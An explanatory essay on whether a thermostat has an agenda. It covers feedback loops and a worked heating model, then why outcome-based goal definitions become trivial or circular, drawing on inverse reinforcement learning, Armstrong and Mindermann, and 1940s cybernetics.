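# Whether a thermostat has an agenda, and why agendas are hard to define without circularity

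## What a thermostat does, and what is being asked about it

A thermostat senses temperature and switches a heater or cooler to keep a room, an oven or a water tank near a chosen temperature. It is a stock example in philosophy and artificial intelligence because it is about the simplest thing that people describe as wanting or trying to do something. Everybody understands the sentence "It wants the room at 20 °C", but whether it is true is harder to settle. An agenda is the outcome that a system is supposedly trying to bring about (most writers say "goal" or "purpose"), and it is not obvious that a metal coil and a switch can have one rather than just behave as if they did.

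Researchers still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that acts on its surroundings "in pursuit of its own agenda", and accepted that a thermostat qualifies. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still quotes that definition and lists the thermostat as a reactive case in its table of functional agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a delegated system and not an agent, because it only compares the current temperature with a stored value. Both sides know how a thermostat works, so it makes sense to describe the mechanism first.

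### The loop

The mechanism is easy to see in older wall units. Dubberly (2020), in *Systems Theory in Design*, draws one whose sensor is a coil of two metals. As the room cools, the coil bends towards a fixed contact screw, and when they touch, current flows to the heater. As the room warms, the coil bends away and breaks the circuit. A lever moves the coil nearer to the screw or further from it. Moving it nearer makes the room warmer, because the coil then needs less cooling to reach the screw. The lever's position is the set point, the value stored physically in the controller with which the device compares its measurement. The comparison consists of whether the coil touches the screw, so the unit needs no stored number and no subtraction.

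Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses a household furnace to introduce control engineering's general names for the parts. The sensor measures the variable. The controller calculates the difference between the measurement and the set point. The actuator, here the furnace, is whatever can raise or lower the variable. The process is the house, and its output is the room temperature. A disturbance is an outside influence on that temperature, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, or an open door. A feedback controller is a device that measures a variable and acts on the difference between the measurement and a set value.

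FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of another control textbook, defines feedback as an interaction between two or more systems that influence each other. The heater warms the air, the air bends the coil, and the coil switches the heater. Engineers call this circle a closed loop, and if the circle is broken, they call the loop open. A heater on a timer is open-loop because nothing about the room affects the switch, so it runs the same hours in January and in May.

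Most thermostats also switch the heater on and off at slightly different temperatures. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains that with a single switching temperature, noise in the reading would turn the heater on and off rapidly whenever the temperature was near the set point. Engineers call the difference hysteresis. Between the two temperatures, the thermostat leaves the heater as it is.

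### A room in numbers

Suppose the heater comes on when the room falls below 19.5 °C and goes off when the room rises above 20.5 °C, so that the set point is 20 °C with half a degree of slack on either side. Zhang and Baillieul (2013), in *A Packetized Direct Load Control Mechanism for Demand Side Management*, use an established equation for an air-conditioned room. Reverse the sign of the machine's contribution and it serves for a heated one:

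$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} + G\,u - T}{\tau}$$

$T$ is the room temperature and $T_{out}$ the temperature outside. The switch $u$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Running constantly at full power, the heater would eventually hold the room $G$ degrees above the outside temperature, and we set $G$ to 25 °C. The time constant $\tau$, which we set to 5 hours, measures how slowly the room warms or cools.

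The room's temperature drifts towards an equilibrium, which is the outside temperature when the heater is off and 25 degrees above that when the heater is on. The drift slows as the temperature gets closer to equilibrium. Under constant conditions, the remaining gap shrinks by about 63% in any 5 hours.

Solving the equation gives the time the room needs to cross the band between the two switching temperatures, upwards with the heater on and downwards with it off:

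$$t_{on} = \tau \ln\frac{T_{out}+G-19.5}{T_{out}+G-20.5} \qquad t_{off} = \tau \ln\frac{20.5-T_{out}}{19.5-T_{out}}$$

On a day when it is 5 °C outside, the equilibrium with the heater on is 30 °C, and

$$t_{on} = 5\ln\frac{10.5}{9.5} \approx 0.50 \text{ h} \qquad t_{off} = 5\ln\frac{15.5}{14.5} \approx 0.33 \text{ h}$$

which is 30 minutes on and 20 minutes off. When the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, the same formulas give $5\ln(5.5/4.5)$, about 60 minutes on, and $5\ln(20.5/19.5)$, about 15 minutes off.

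| Outside | Equilibrium with heater on | Heater on | Heater off | Share of time on | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 30 °C | 30 min | 20 min | 60% | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 25 °C | 60 min | 15 min | 80% | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| −10 °C | 15 °C | always | never | 100% | falls towards 15 °C |

We can check the first two rows with a quick calculation. To hold an average of 20 °C, the heater must supply, on average, the difference between 20 °C and the outside temperature, so it runs for a share $(20 - T_{out})/25$ of the time. That is 15/25, or 60%, on the milder day and 20/25, or 80%, on the colder one.

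Comparing a thermostat with a timer shows what the feedback loop contributes. When it is 5 °C outside, a timer that runs the heater for 30 minutes and then turns it off for 20 keeps the room at an average of 20 °C, just as the thermostat does. If the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, the timer still runs the heater 60% of the time, and the room's average falls to 15 °C. The thermostat keeps the average at 20 °C by running the heater more of the time.

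At −10 °C outside, the heater would have to run 30/25, or 120%, of the time, which is impossible. Once the room has cooled to 19.5 °C, the heater comes on and stays on, but the room keeps cooling toward 15 °C, reaching about 16.7 °C after five hours. Zhang and Baillieul assume that their air conditioners have enough capacity to avoid this problem. Pearson likewise requires a furnace to produce more heat than the house loses "on the worst day". In this room, even a heater that runs constantly cannot maintain 19.5 °C when the outside temperature is below −5.5 °C. If it is 30 °C outside, the heater stays off and the room warms to 30 °C, since the device cannot cool it.

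The numbers are invented but plausible. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) models an air-conditioned room with a time constant of 3.6 hours and a machine that shifts the equilibrium by 28 °C, which gives phases of 20 minutes of cooling and 27 minutes of warming. The equation leaves out the heat that remains in a real heating element for a while after the current stops. This heat makes the temperature overshoot the band, as the Exeter page shows for a small cooker.

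### Where the thermostat ends

So far, "the thermostat" has sometimes meant the unit on the wall and sometimes the whole heating system, as it does in everyday speech. Whether the thermostat has an agenda may depend on which one is meant, so the distinction matters here even though it usually doesn't.

The system boundary is the line between a system and its surroundings, and it determines what counts as input and output. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate that this line can reasonably go in several places. If the boundary encloses only the wall unit, the input is the temperature of the air at the coil, and the output is a contact that is open or closed. If it also encloses the heater, the output is heat. If it encloses the room too, the inputs are the weather and open doors, and the output is a room temperature that stays within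 half a degree of 20 °C for any steady outside temperature from about −5 °C to 20 °C.

An input-output mapping is the rule that gives a system's output for each input, whatever mechanism carries it out. The wall unit's contact is closed below 19.5 °C and open above 20.5 °C, and between those thresholds it stays as it was. At 20 °C, the contact may be open or closed depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so the input has to include that threshold as well as the present temperature. Either a coil and a screw or a microchip with a digital sensor can carry out this mapping.

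On the night at −10 °C, nothing has gone wrong within the tight boundary. The air is below 19.5 °C and the contact is closed, as the mapping requires. When it was 0 °C outside, the same was true for an hour at a time. The failure shows up only if we draw the boundary wide enough to include the room.

### Whose goal it is

Everyone agrees that a thermostat's user and designer have goals. The user wants to be comfortable, probably without a large bill. The designer wants a product that keeps users comfortable, and set up the mechanism to do that. It is easy to infer from these goals that the device has a goal of its own, but they don't show that it does.

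A thermostat's goal, if it has one, can differ from its owner's. Pearson's chapter describes a kitchen renovation that put one author's new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the area around the thermostat is warm, the heating stays off, and the author freezes in his study. The thermostat is working perfectly, so any goal it has must be one that a hot wall satisfies, which rules out the author's comfort.

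Zhang and Baillieul's scheme adds a central operator. Users choose the set points, but the operator controls the switches of all the air conditioners in a building. It hands out running time in fixed portions to smooth the building's demand for electricity while keeping every room within a comfort band. Each switch now serves both the user, who wants a cool room, and the operator, who wants steady demand. Nobody would say that the air conditioner has an interest in the power grid, so it is fair to ask why anyone would say it has an interest in the room.

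Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a designer's goal also belongs to the device. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook section, describes preferences, such as one for a pleasant room, as "embedded in the thermostat", and adds that an agent's preferences are often its designer's. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a machine that fires at blue objects, calls it "a confusion of levels" to credit the machine with its makers' goal. The oven story favours at least listing the designer's goals and the device's separately, but it does not show that the same goal cannot belong to both. Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's own agenda to contain goals "designed in by some other agent", and discuss these alongside the drives that evolution gave animals.

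### Three questions in one

Even after we set aside the user and the designer, the question "Does the thermostat have an agenda?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

The question may be whether describing the thermostat by an outcome is useful. Someone who knows only that the set point is 20 °C and that the heater is big enough can predict the room's temperature on both a mild day and a freezing one without using the equation. The benefit is debatable, since the equation is not very hard. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it modest. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that people can understand simple thermostats well without crediting them with beliefs, but maintained, partly to provoke, that crediting them with beliefs is still legitimate. So he did not think usefulness was the whole issue.

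The question may instead be whether having that outcome as a goal is a fact about the device itself, true even if nobody ever described it. The obvious candidate for the goal is the lever, because moving it changes the temperature at which the room settles. But examining the lever more closely cannot establish whether it is a goal or merely a part that controls the temperature.

Finally, someone may be asking whether the outcome matters to the device. At −10 °C the user puts on a coat and worries about the pipes, while the thermostat's contact stays closed. The question is whether anything has gone badly for the thermostat. A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, but people disagree about whether a ranking is enough for a real preference or whether something has to go better or worse for whoever has it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary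 Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) suggests that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it "merely reacts". That is probably right about most people, but "merely reacts" could express two different objections, either that the device contains no goal or that it has nothing to lose.

There are four positions on these questions. The first is that feedback is enough for a goal. It goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who in 1943 described purposeful behaviour as controlled by how far an object is from its goal. The second, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has an agenda to the extent that it is useful to take the "intentional stance" towards it, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Some philosophers reject both views and hold that if one simple mechanical description already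 covers everything a device does, adding an agenda explains nothing more. Others hold that a system can have a preference only if something is at stake for the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes this position. It grants that a thermostat and a living cell both show stable behaviour, but holds that the norms behind that stability have different origins.

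## Defining an agenda by the outcome that organises behaviour

All four positions require a way to identify which outcome counts as the agenda. The simplest proposal is based only on what the system does. An outcome G is a system's agenda if, for each input, the system produces the output that would best bring G about. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Each time, that is the better of its two options for getting the room near 20 °C, so by this definition its agenda is a room near 20 °C.

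### The formula and its appeal

Let $X$ be the set of inputs the system can receive and $Y$ the set of outputs it can give. Let $f$ be its input-output mapping, so that $f(x)$ is the output it gives on input $x$. Finally, let $V_G(x,y)$ be a score for how fully G comes about if the system gives output $y$ on input $x$. Then G is an agenda of the system if

$$f(x) \in \underset{y \in Y}{\arg\max}\; V_G(x, y) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

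"Arg max" means the outputs with the highest score, and ∈ means that $f(x)$ is one of them. More than one output can have the highest score. "For every" includes inputs that may never occur, so what the thermostat would do at 35 °C counts even if the room never gets that warm.

To try the formula out, we can cut the thermostat down to two readings, cold (18 °C) and warm (22 °C), and two outputs, on and off. When it is 5 °C outside, the equation for the heated room gives these temperatures an hour later:

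| Reading now | Heater on for an hour | Heater off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, 18 °C | 20.2 °C | 15.6 °C |
| Warm, 22 °C | 23.5 °C | 18.9 °C |

If G is "near 20 °C", the score is higher the closer the later temperature is to 20 °C. In the cold room, "on" scores higher because it leads to 20.2 °C, while "off" leads to 15.6 °C. In the warm room, "off" scores higher because it leads to 18.9 °C, while "on" leads to 23.5 °C. The thermostat switches on in the cold room and off in the warm room, so it satisfies the definition.

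This formula is appealing partly because it mentions no mind, so it applies equally to a person who puts on a jumper, a lizard that moves into the sun and a coil that touches a screw. Two devices with the same mapping get the same agenda, whether they are made of metal or silicon. The formula also resembles how people try to work out what somebody is up to, by watching and asking what the behaviour would be good for. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* likewise does not require an agent to know its preferences explicitly, and treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption. That assumption may suit a drug-sniffing dog, while another dog can be modelled as part of the environment.

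Which output is "best" depends on when the outcome is judged. Suppose it is −10 °C outside and the afternoon sun has warmed the room to 21 °C. An ordinary working thermostat leaves the heater off, because 21 °C is above its upper threshold. In an hour, the room would be at 15.4 °C with the heater off and 19.9 °C with it on, so leaving it off is the wrong output for "near 20 °C" if the outcome is judged an hour ahead. It is the right output if the outcome is judged a minute ahead, because the room cools towards 20 °C faster with the heater off. Someone other than the thermostat has to choose the time that the definition uses.

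### Four wirings, four agendas

A bigger difficulty appears when we apply the definition to thermostats that somebody has wired up differently. With two readings and two outputs there are only four possible mappings:

| Wiring | Cold room | Warm room | Agenda according to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | on | off | near 20 °C |
| Reversed | off | on | away from 20 °C |
| Always on | on | on | as hot as possible |
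| Always off | off | off | as cold as possible |

The table of temperatures confirms each row. For example, the reversed wiring is best for "away from 20 °C" because its output is "off" in the cold room, which takes the room to 15.6 °C, and "on" in the warm room, which takes it to 23.5 °C.

So all four have an agenda, as would any other device with these inputs and outputs. Even a thermostat with a flat battery, or one that has never been installed, has an agenda, because it counts as "always off". The triviality problem is that every behaviour serves some outcome. If having an agenda only means satisfying the formula for some G, we learn nothing about thermostats from the claim that they have one.

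Banning odd goals like "away from 20 °C" doesn't help much, because some sensible goals have the same form. A caterer, for example, wants soup steaming or chilled but never lukewarm.

The definition keeps some content when we name the outcome, though the claim that the device has some agenda or other is empty. "Its agenda is a room near 20 °C" is true of one wiring and false of three. Someone who has only seen the heater come on in a cold room can use this claim to predict that it will go off in a warm one. If they instead took the agenda to be a room "as hot as possible", they would predict that it will stay on.

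Even the named outcome is imprecise. With only two readings, the normal wiring is the best one for any target between 17.9 and 21.2 °C, because throughout that range "on" brings the cold room closer to the target and "off" brings the warm room closer. Finer readings would narrow the range, but they wouldn't rule out extra conditions on the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at the same goal plus a further detail. In their example, a mouse heading for cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Experiments with substitute cheeses could distinguish some of these goals, but an experimenter has much less to vary with a thermostat.

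The reversed wiring is also a problem for a more careful version of the idea. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) predicts its behaviour, allowing for any level of competence in pursuing that utility. A footnote points out that a system that reliably minimises the utility can score just as high as one that maximises it. By that measure, the reversed thermostat is as much directed at 20 °C as the normal one. The footnote suggests giving a negative score to any system that does worse than random choice. That would distinguish the two thermostats when the utility function rewards temperatures near 20 °C, but the reversed one would still get the top score for a utility function that rewards temperatures away from 20 °C.

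### Agendas that fit by construction

So far each wiring came with an agenda that a person might have. For more complicated behaviour, such an agenda may be hard to find, but a mechanical recipe always produces one. Give a score of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else:

$$V(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system's own output is then always the best one, because the score is defined that way. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around and still maximises some utility function.

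One objection is that this function scores acts, while an agenda is supposed to concern an outcome. We can meet it by scoring only the temperature of the room an hour later. Suppose an erratic thermostat has three readings and turns the heater on at 18 °C, off at 20 °C and on at 22 °C. In the room above, that leads to 20.2, 17.3 and 23.5 °C respectively. If those three temperatures score 1 and all others score 0, the erratic thermostat has an agenda defined only by the temperature of the room.

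In this room, as long as the outside temperature stays at 5 °C, this kind of trick works for any number of readings. At every reading, the two outputs lead to temperatures about 4.5 degrees apart, so each choice ranks one temperature against another that is about 4.5 degrees higher. These comparisons never form a loop, so they can't contradict one another, and some score will always agree with all of them. Restricting agendas to outcomes is therefore not enough. One would have to restrict them to sensible outcomes, and the formula doesn't specify which outcomes are sensible.

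At the other extreme is a score that is the same for every outcome, which makes every possible behaviour optimal. This case is well known in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the reverse task of finding a reward for which a given policy, or rule for acting, is optimal. They named as a key issue the large set of rewards that fit the same policy. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024), which follow their method, list a reward of zero everywhere as a solution for any policy. Rajcic and Søgaard's cheese-craving stone is a similar case. A stone can't move, so its behaviour is no worse than the best available to it, and a careless definition would count it as pursuing cheese perfectly.

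Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward. But in the two-by-two thermostat, if scores can range from 0 to 1, the device's behaviour stands out most under the score that gives 1 to whatever the device does, which is the same score the recipe produces.

Between the recipe and the zero reward lies a whole family of rewards that fit equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the family for a decision-maker that looks ahead:

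$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The discount factor $\beta$, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. The function $h$ can be anything. Suppose $h$ is 10 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. The new reward adds a bonus for arriving in a warm room and subtracts 10 points for being in one. Over time each bonus cancels the penalty that follows it, so the total changes by a fixed amount that depends only on the starting state. The system can't affect that amount, so the same behaviour is best under both rewards, even though one of them appears to favour warm rooms. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data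 are.

Observers can narrow the family of possible rewards by varying the agent's circumstances. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, watching the same agent in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions lets an observer identify the reward up to a constant. However, this result assumes that the observer already knows how the agent chooses actions based on its reward.

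### Three ways of going in a circle

The definition fits everything, which is a problem in itself. Arguments about agendas also tend to be circular, and there are at least three kinds of circularity, which people often confuse.

One circularity is in the explanation. An observer sees the heater come on when the room is cold, infers that the thermostat is out to keep the room at 20 °C, and then uses that aim to explain why the heater came on. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the approach they criticise in nearly these terms, as treating a goal as the cause of whatever behaviour goes with having it. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measurement of the system itself.

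A definition of an agenda can also be circular because it uses words such as "error" and "correction", which already assume a goal. Defining an agenda as the outcome towards which a system corrects its errors seems to avoid the triviality problem, since it includes the normally wired thermostat and excludes the reversed one, which makes errors worse. But both devices register the same difference between the reading and 20 °C. That difference is an error, and the response to it a correction, only if the room ought to be at 20 °C. If the room ought to be away from 20 °C, then a reading of 20 °C is the error and the reversed thermostat corrects it. "Success" and "malfunction" have the same problem. So does the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour by its distance from a goal, unless the goal can be identified in some other way.

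Definitions of an agent can be circular in the same way. In *Agents*, the computer scientist John Sowa defines an agent as something that can act on purpose, and a purpose as an intention of some agent. Franklin and Graesser define an agent as a thing that pursues its own agenda, so avoiding the same circularity requires an account of agendas that doesn't mention agents.

The last circle connects goals with beliefs. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is below 20 °C (we can ignore the gap between its two thresholds). Perhaps it wants 20 °C and reads the temperature correctly. Or perhaps it wants 17 °C and reads 3 degrees too low, so that it takes a room at 20 °C for one at 17 °C. These two devices switch at exactly the same moments. So does one that wants 23 °C and reads 3 degrees too high. If $g$ is the temperature it wants and $b$ is the number of degrees by which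 it reads too high, then

$$\text{switching temperature} = g - b$$

and behaviour reveals only the left-hand side. To find out what the thermostat wants, we must know what it takes the temperature to be, and to find that out, we must know what it wants.

The printed scale on the dial does not settle which outcome organises the thermostat's behaviour. If the lever points to 17 and the room stays at 20, the owner will call the thermostat badly calibrated. But the scale is there for the owner, and scratching off the numbers would not change the coil, the screw or the heating.

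The example of the freezing study in Pearson's chapter can also be described in two ways. The goal of the thermostat behind the hot oven wall may be warm air at its coil, in which case that goal is met. Or its goal may be a warm house, in which case it is mistaking the wall's temperature for the house's. The conclusion that a hot wall satisfies whatever goal the device has assumes the first description.

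### The planner and the reward

The calibration example varies only one kind of mistake, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) allow every kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching their behaviour, given that people are irrational in ways that are not just random noise.

They split the person into two parts. The reward $R$ says what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward into behaviour, and contains all the person's cleverness, biases and blunders. If the behaviour is the policy $\pi$, then any pair with

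$$p(R) = \pi$$

is a candidate. They assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes a line. Let the planner produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and then it produces $\pi$ from this one. So the behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. For a normally wired thermostat, all of the following pairs give "on when cold, off when warm":

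| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best output | Near 20 °C |
| Picks the worst output | Away from 20 °C |
| Picks the best output | 1 for whatever the normal wiring does |
| Follows the normal wiring regardless of the reward | As hot as possible |
| Follows the normal wiring regardless of the reward | Zero everywhere |

Most people would like to discard every row but the top one because the others are contrived. The natural justification is Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that the razor doesn't justify discarding the other rows.

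Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The contrived pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be, because "Follow this policy regardless, and the reward is zero" takes only a description of the policy and a few more symbols. The second row of the table is also simple to describe, because it is the first row with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who competently pursues an outcome from someone who loathes it and always blunders into it.

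Their results depend on the choice of programming language, as they admit, because the language determines how long each program is. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and all others are enormously long. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations like changing a sign have short programs, but nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. I don't think this matters much for a thermostat, since anyone who designed a language to make "wants 20 °C" short would already have assumed the answer.

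Their remaining claim is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved, that the sensible account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible account would have to state the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is probably right about people, but it doesn't carry over to the thermostat, which has no psychology to describe. "Pick the output that gets the room nearest to 20 °C" is about as short as "on below 20, off above". The sensible account of a thermostat is therefore roughly as simple as its rivals, which still isn't enough reason to choose it.

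Observing the thermostat in other rooms can identify its reward only if the observer knows the planner. If the planner is unknown, the thermostat might be following its wiring regardless of the reward, and it would do the same in every room. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People agree fairly often about what other people want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

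### Which circles do harm

Circular definitions aren't always defective. Sowa thinks they are inevitable for the basic terms of any theory, and gives Newton's equation $F = ma$ as an example. It can define force in terms of mass and acceleration, or mass in terms of force and acceleration. In his view, only the laws that connect such terms define them.

The comparison with force and mass shows what makes a circle harmless. If a spring stretched by a fixed amount accelerates one trolley at 2 metres per second squared and a second trolley at 1, the second has twice the mass of the first. If the same spring, stretched by the same amount, then pulls the two trolleys tied together, the equation predicts an acceleration of two thirds of a metre per second squared. Force and mass are defined together, so neither has to be measured before the other. The circle is harmless because the first two pulls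 fix the terms and the third could show that the equation and the definitions together are wrong.

Explaining behaviour by an agenda inferred from that same behaviour is circular, but this does harm only when the agenda predicts nothing further. Suppose someone infers from a mild day, when the heater runs for 60% of the time, that the thermostat's agenda is "near 20 °C". The claim predicts that the heater will run for 80% of the time on a colder day. That could turn out false, and it would be false of a timer. With a two-reading thermostat, the agenda soon has nothing left to predict, because we have seen everything the thermostat does once we have seen it in a cold room and a warm room.

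The comparison with physics works up to a point for goals and beliefs. If we doubled every force and every mass, the trolleys would behave the same, and we would conclude that we had only changed the unit, not that there is a hidden fact about how big masses really are. Perhaps "wants 20 and reads correctly" and "wants 17 and reads 3 too low" are likewise two descriptions of the same state. Adding circuits to the thermostat supports this. Suppose the same sensor also controls a frost alarm that goes off at 8 °C. The alarm may be for 8 °C with a correct sensor, or for 5 °C with a sensor that reads 3 too low. Each new circuit adds one switching temperature and one unknown goal, so we can always shift all the goals and the reading by the same amount.

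We usually think there is a fact about whether a person has a false belief or different goals. Someone who thinks the room is colder than it is will also say so, fetch a blanket and worry about the plants. These acts involve very different goals, and it soon becomes absurd to reinterpret all of those goals to avoid attributing one false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann would point out that this is absurd by the standards people share about one another. Still, a person's behaviour provides plenty of evidence for applying those standards, while a coil that only opens and closes one contact provides almost none.

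The minus signs are a more serious problem than the 3 degrees. A device that wants 20 °C behaves identically to one that hates 20 °C but always picks the worse option, but the difference between them doesn't seem to be a change of unit. The two descriptions imply opposite ways of helping the thermostat. So either some further fact settles which description is right, or nothing counts as helping a thermostat.

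The circularity between "error" and "correction" is the one that joint testing cannot resolve, because using those words doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the difference between two temperatures. For example, we can predict everything a reversed thermostat will do without deciding whether its behaviour is wrong. Defining an agenda as "what the system corrects its errors towards" is therefore viciously circular unless something else determines which outcome is right.

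### Four ways out

This suggests that an agenda can't be just any outcome that fits the behaviour. The definition needs something more, and there are four main candidates.

We could add a requirement about physical structure. We would then open the case and look for a part that represents the outcome, instead of asking which outcome fits. A thermostat has such a part, its lever, but an always-on heater does not. This test also rules out the more elaborate planners, since no part of a coil ranks outcomes and then selects the worst. However, a reversed thermostat may have the same lever and coil, with the contact screw on the other side. We also need to know in advance what sort of part would count. Rajcic and Søgaard see this difficulty in work on artificial neural networks, where researchers train a detector on the internal states of systems they take to be goal-directed and hope it will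 generalise to others, so the detector depends on their choice of examples.

One can instead attribute an agenda only where it helps predict the behaviour by describing it more simply than the mechanism does. This rules out the trivial goal that gives a score of 1 to whatever the system does, because writing down that goal means copying out the system's entire mapping from inputs to outputs. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies the test to three of Dennett's cases. A falling stone fails because "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo passes easily, because its goal of winning is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, an immense list of numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("if it is too cold, start heating") and its goal ("keep the temperature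 close to the setting") are about equally simple.

To meet the demand for varied means, a system must reach the outcome by different routes. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives the example of football, where the ball may start anywhere in the stadium and the players still get it around obstacles and into the goal. Different starting points are not enough, because an always-on heater also takes our room to 30 °C from any starting temperature, as long as it stays 5 °C outside. The thermostat differs from the heater, as it does from the timer, by keeping its room near 20 °C when the weather changes. But it does this with a single switch, so its means have little variety. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition, and would ascribe a goal only where it unites behaviour that no single mechanical description unites.

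The last candidate is an independent standard of success, one that makes 20 °C the right temperature whether or not the device achieves it. The words "error" and "correction" lacked such a standard. It would distinguish the normal wiring from the reversed one, which the other three additions have trouble doing. It would also allow a system to have an agenda and fail at it. A thermostat's owner supplies a standard by wanting a warm room and returning a reversed unit to the shop. For an animal, the standard may be staying alive, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The thermostat has nothing comparable to lose, and if the standard must come from the system itself, the owner's comfort doesn't qualify.

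## The view that feedback is enough for a goal

Engineers built feedback controllers long before anyone used them to explain purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on their history, begins with a water clock made in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria. Water drains faster from a full vessel than from a half-empty one, which would make the clock inaccurate, so he kept the water level constant, much as a float and valve do in a toilet tank. In the 1620s Cornelis Drebbel claimed to have a furnace that could hold any chosen temperature, and in 1788 James Watt invented a governor that kept a steam engine at a steady speed. By 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry was discussing whether devices like the thermostat have purposes.

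The view that grew out of these machines is that a system has a goal if it registers how far a variable is from a certain value and acts to reduce the difference. This test is stricter than asking which outcome the behaviour would serve, because it excludes a heater that is always on.

### From behaviour to feedback

The best-known argument for the view came from wartime research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering judges the project unsuccessful, but credits it as the source of Wiener's idea that purposeful behaviour closes the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, applied the idea to machines, animals and people.

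In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) start by considering only an object's output and input, ignoring what is inside it. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They define behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it.

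Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement, however orderly, leads to no particular final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot.

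"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions thermostats, and a thermostat fits its definitions less neatly than a torpedo does. The wall unit only switches energy that a furnace supplies, so it is passive in the same sense as the paper's soaring bird, and passive behaviour can't be purposeful. If we count the furnace and its fuel as part of the system, the behaviour becomes active. Purposeful behaviour must also aim at a final condition, but the room keeps drifting between 19.5 and 20.5 °C for as long as the heating works. We can extend "final condition" to include staying within a band, but the definition as written doesn't include it.

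Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they defend the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose of getting it to their mouth, not a set of muscle contractions. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this purpose a physiological fact rather than an arbitrary interpretation. But it is a fact because of something about the person, and their stated method leaves out everything inside the object. They have no comparable fact about the torpedo.

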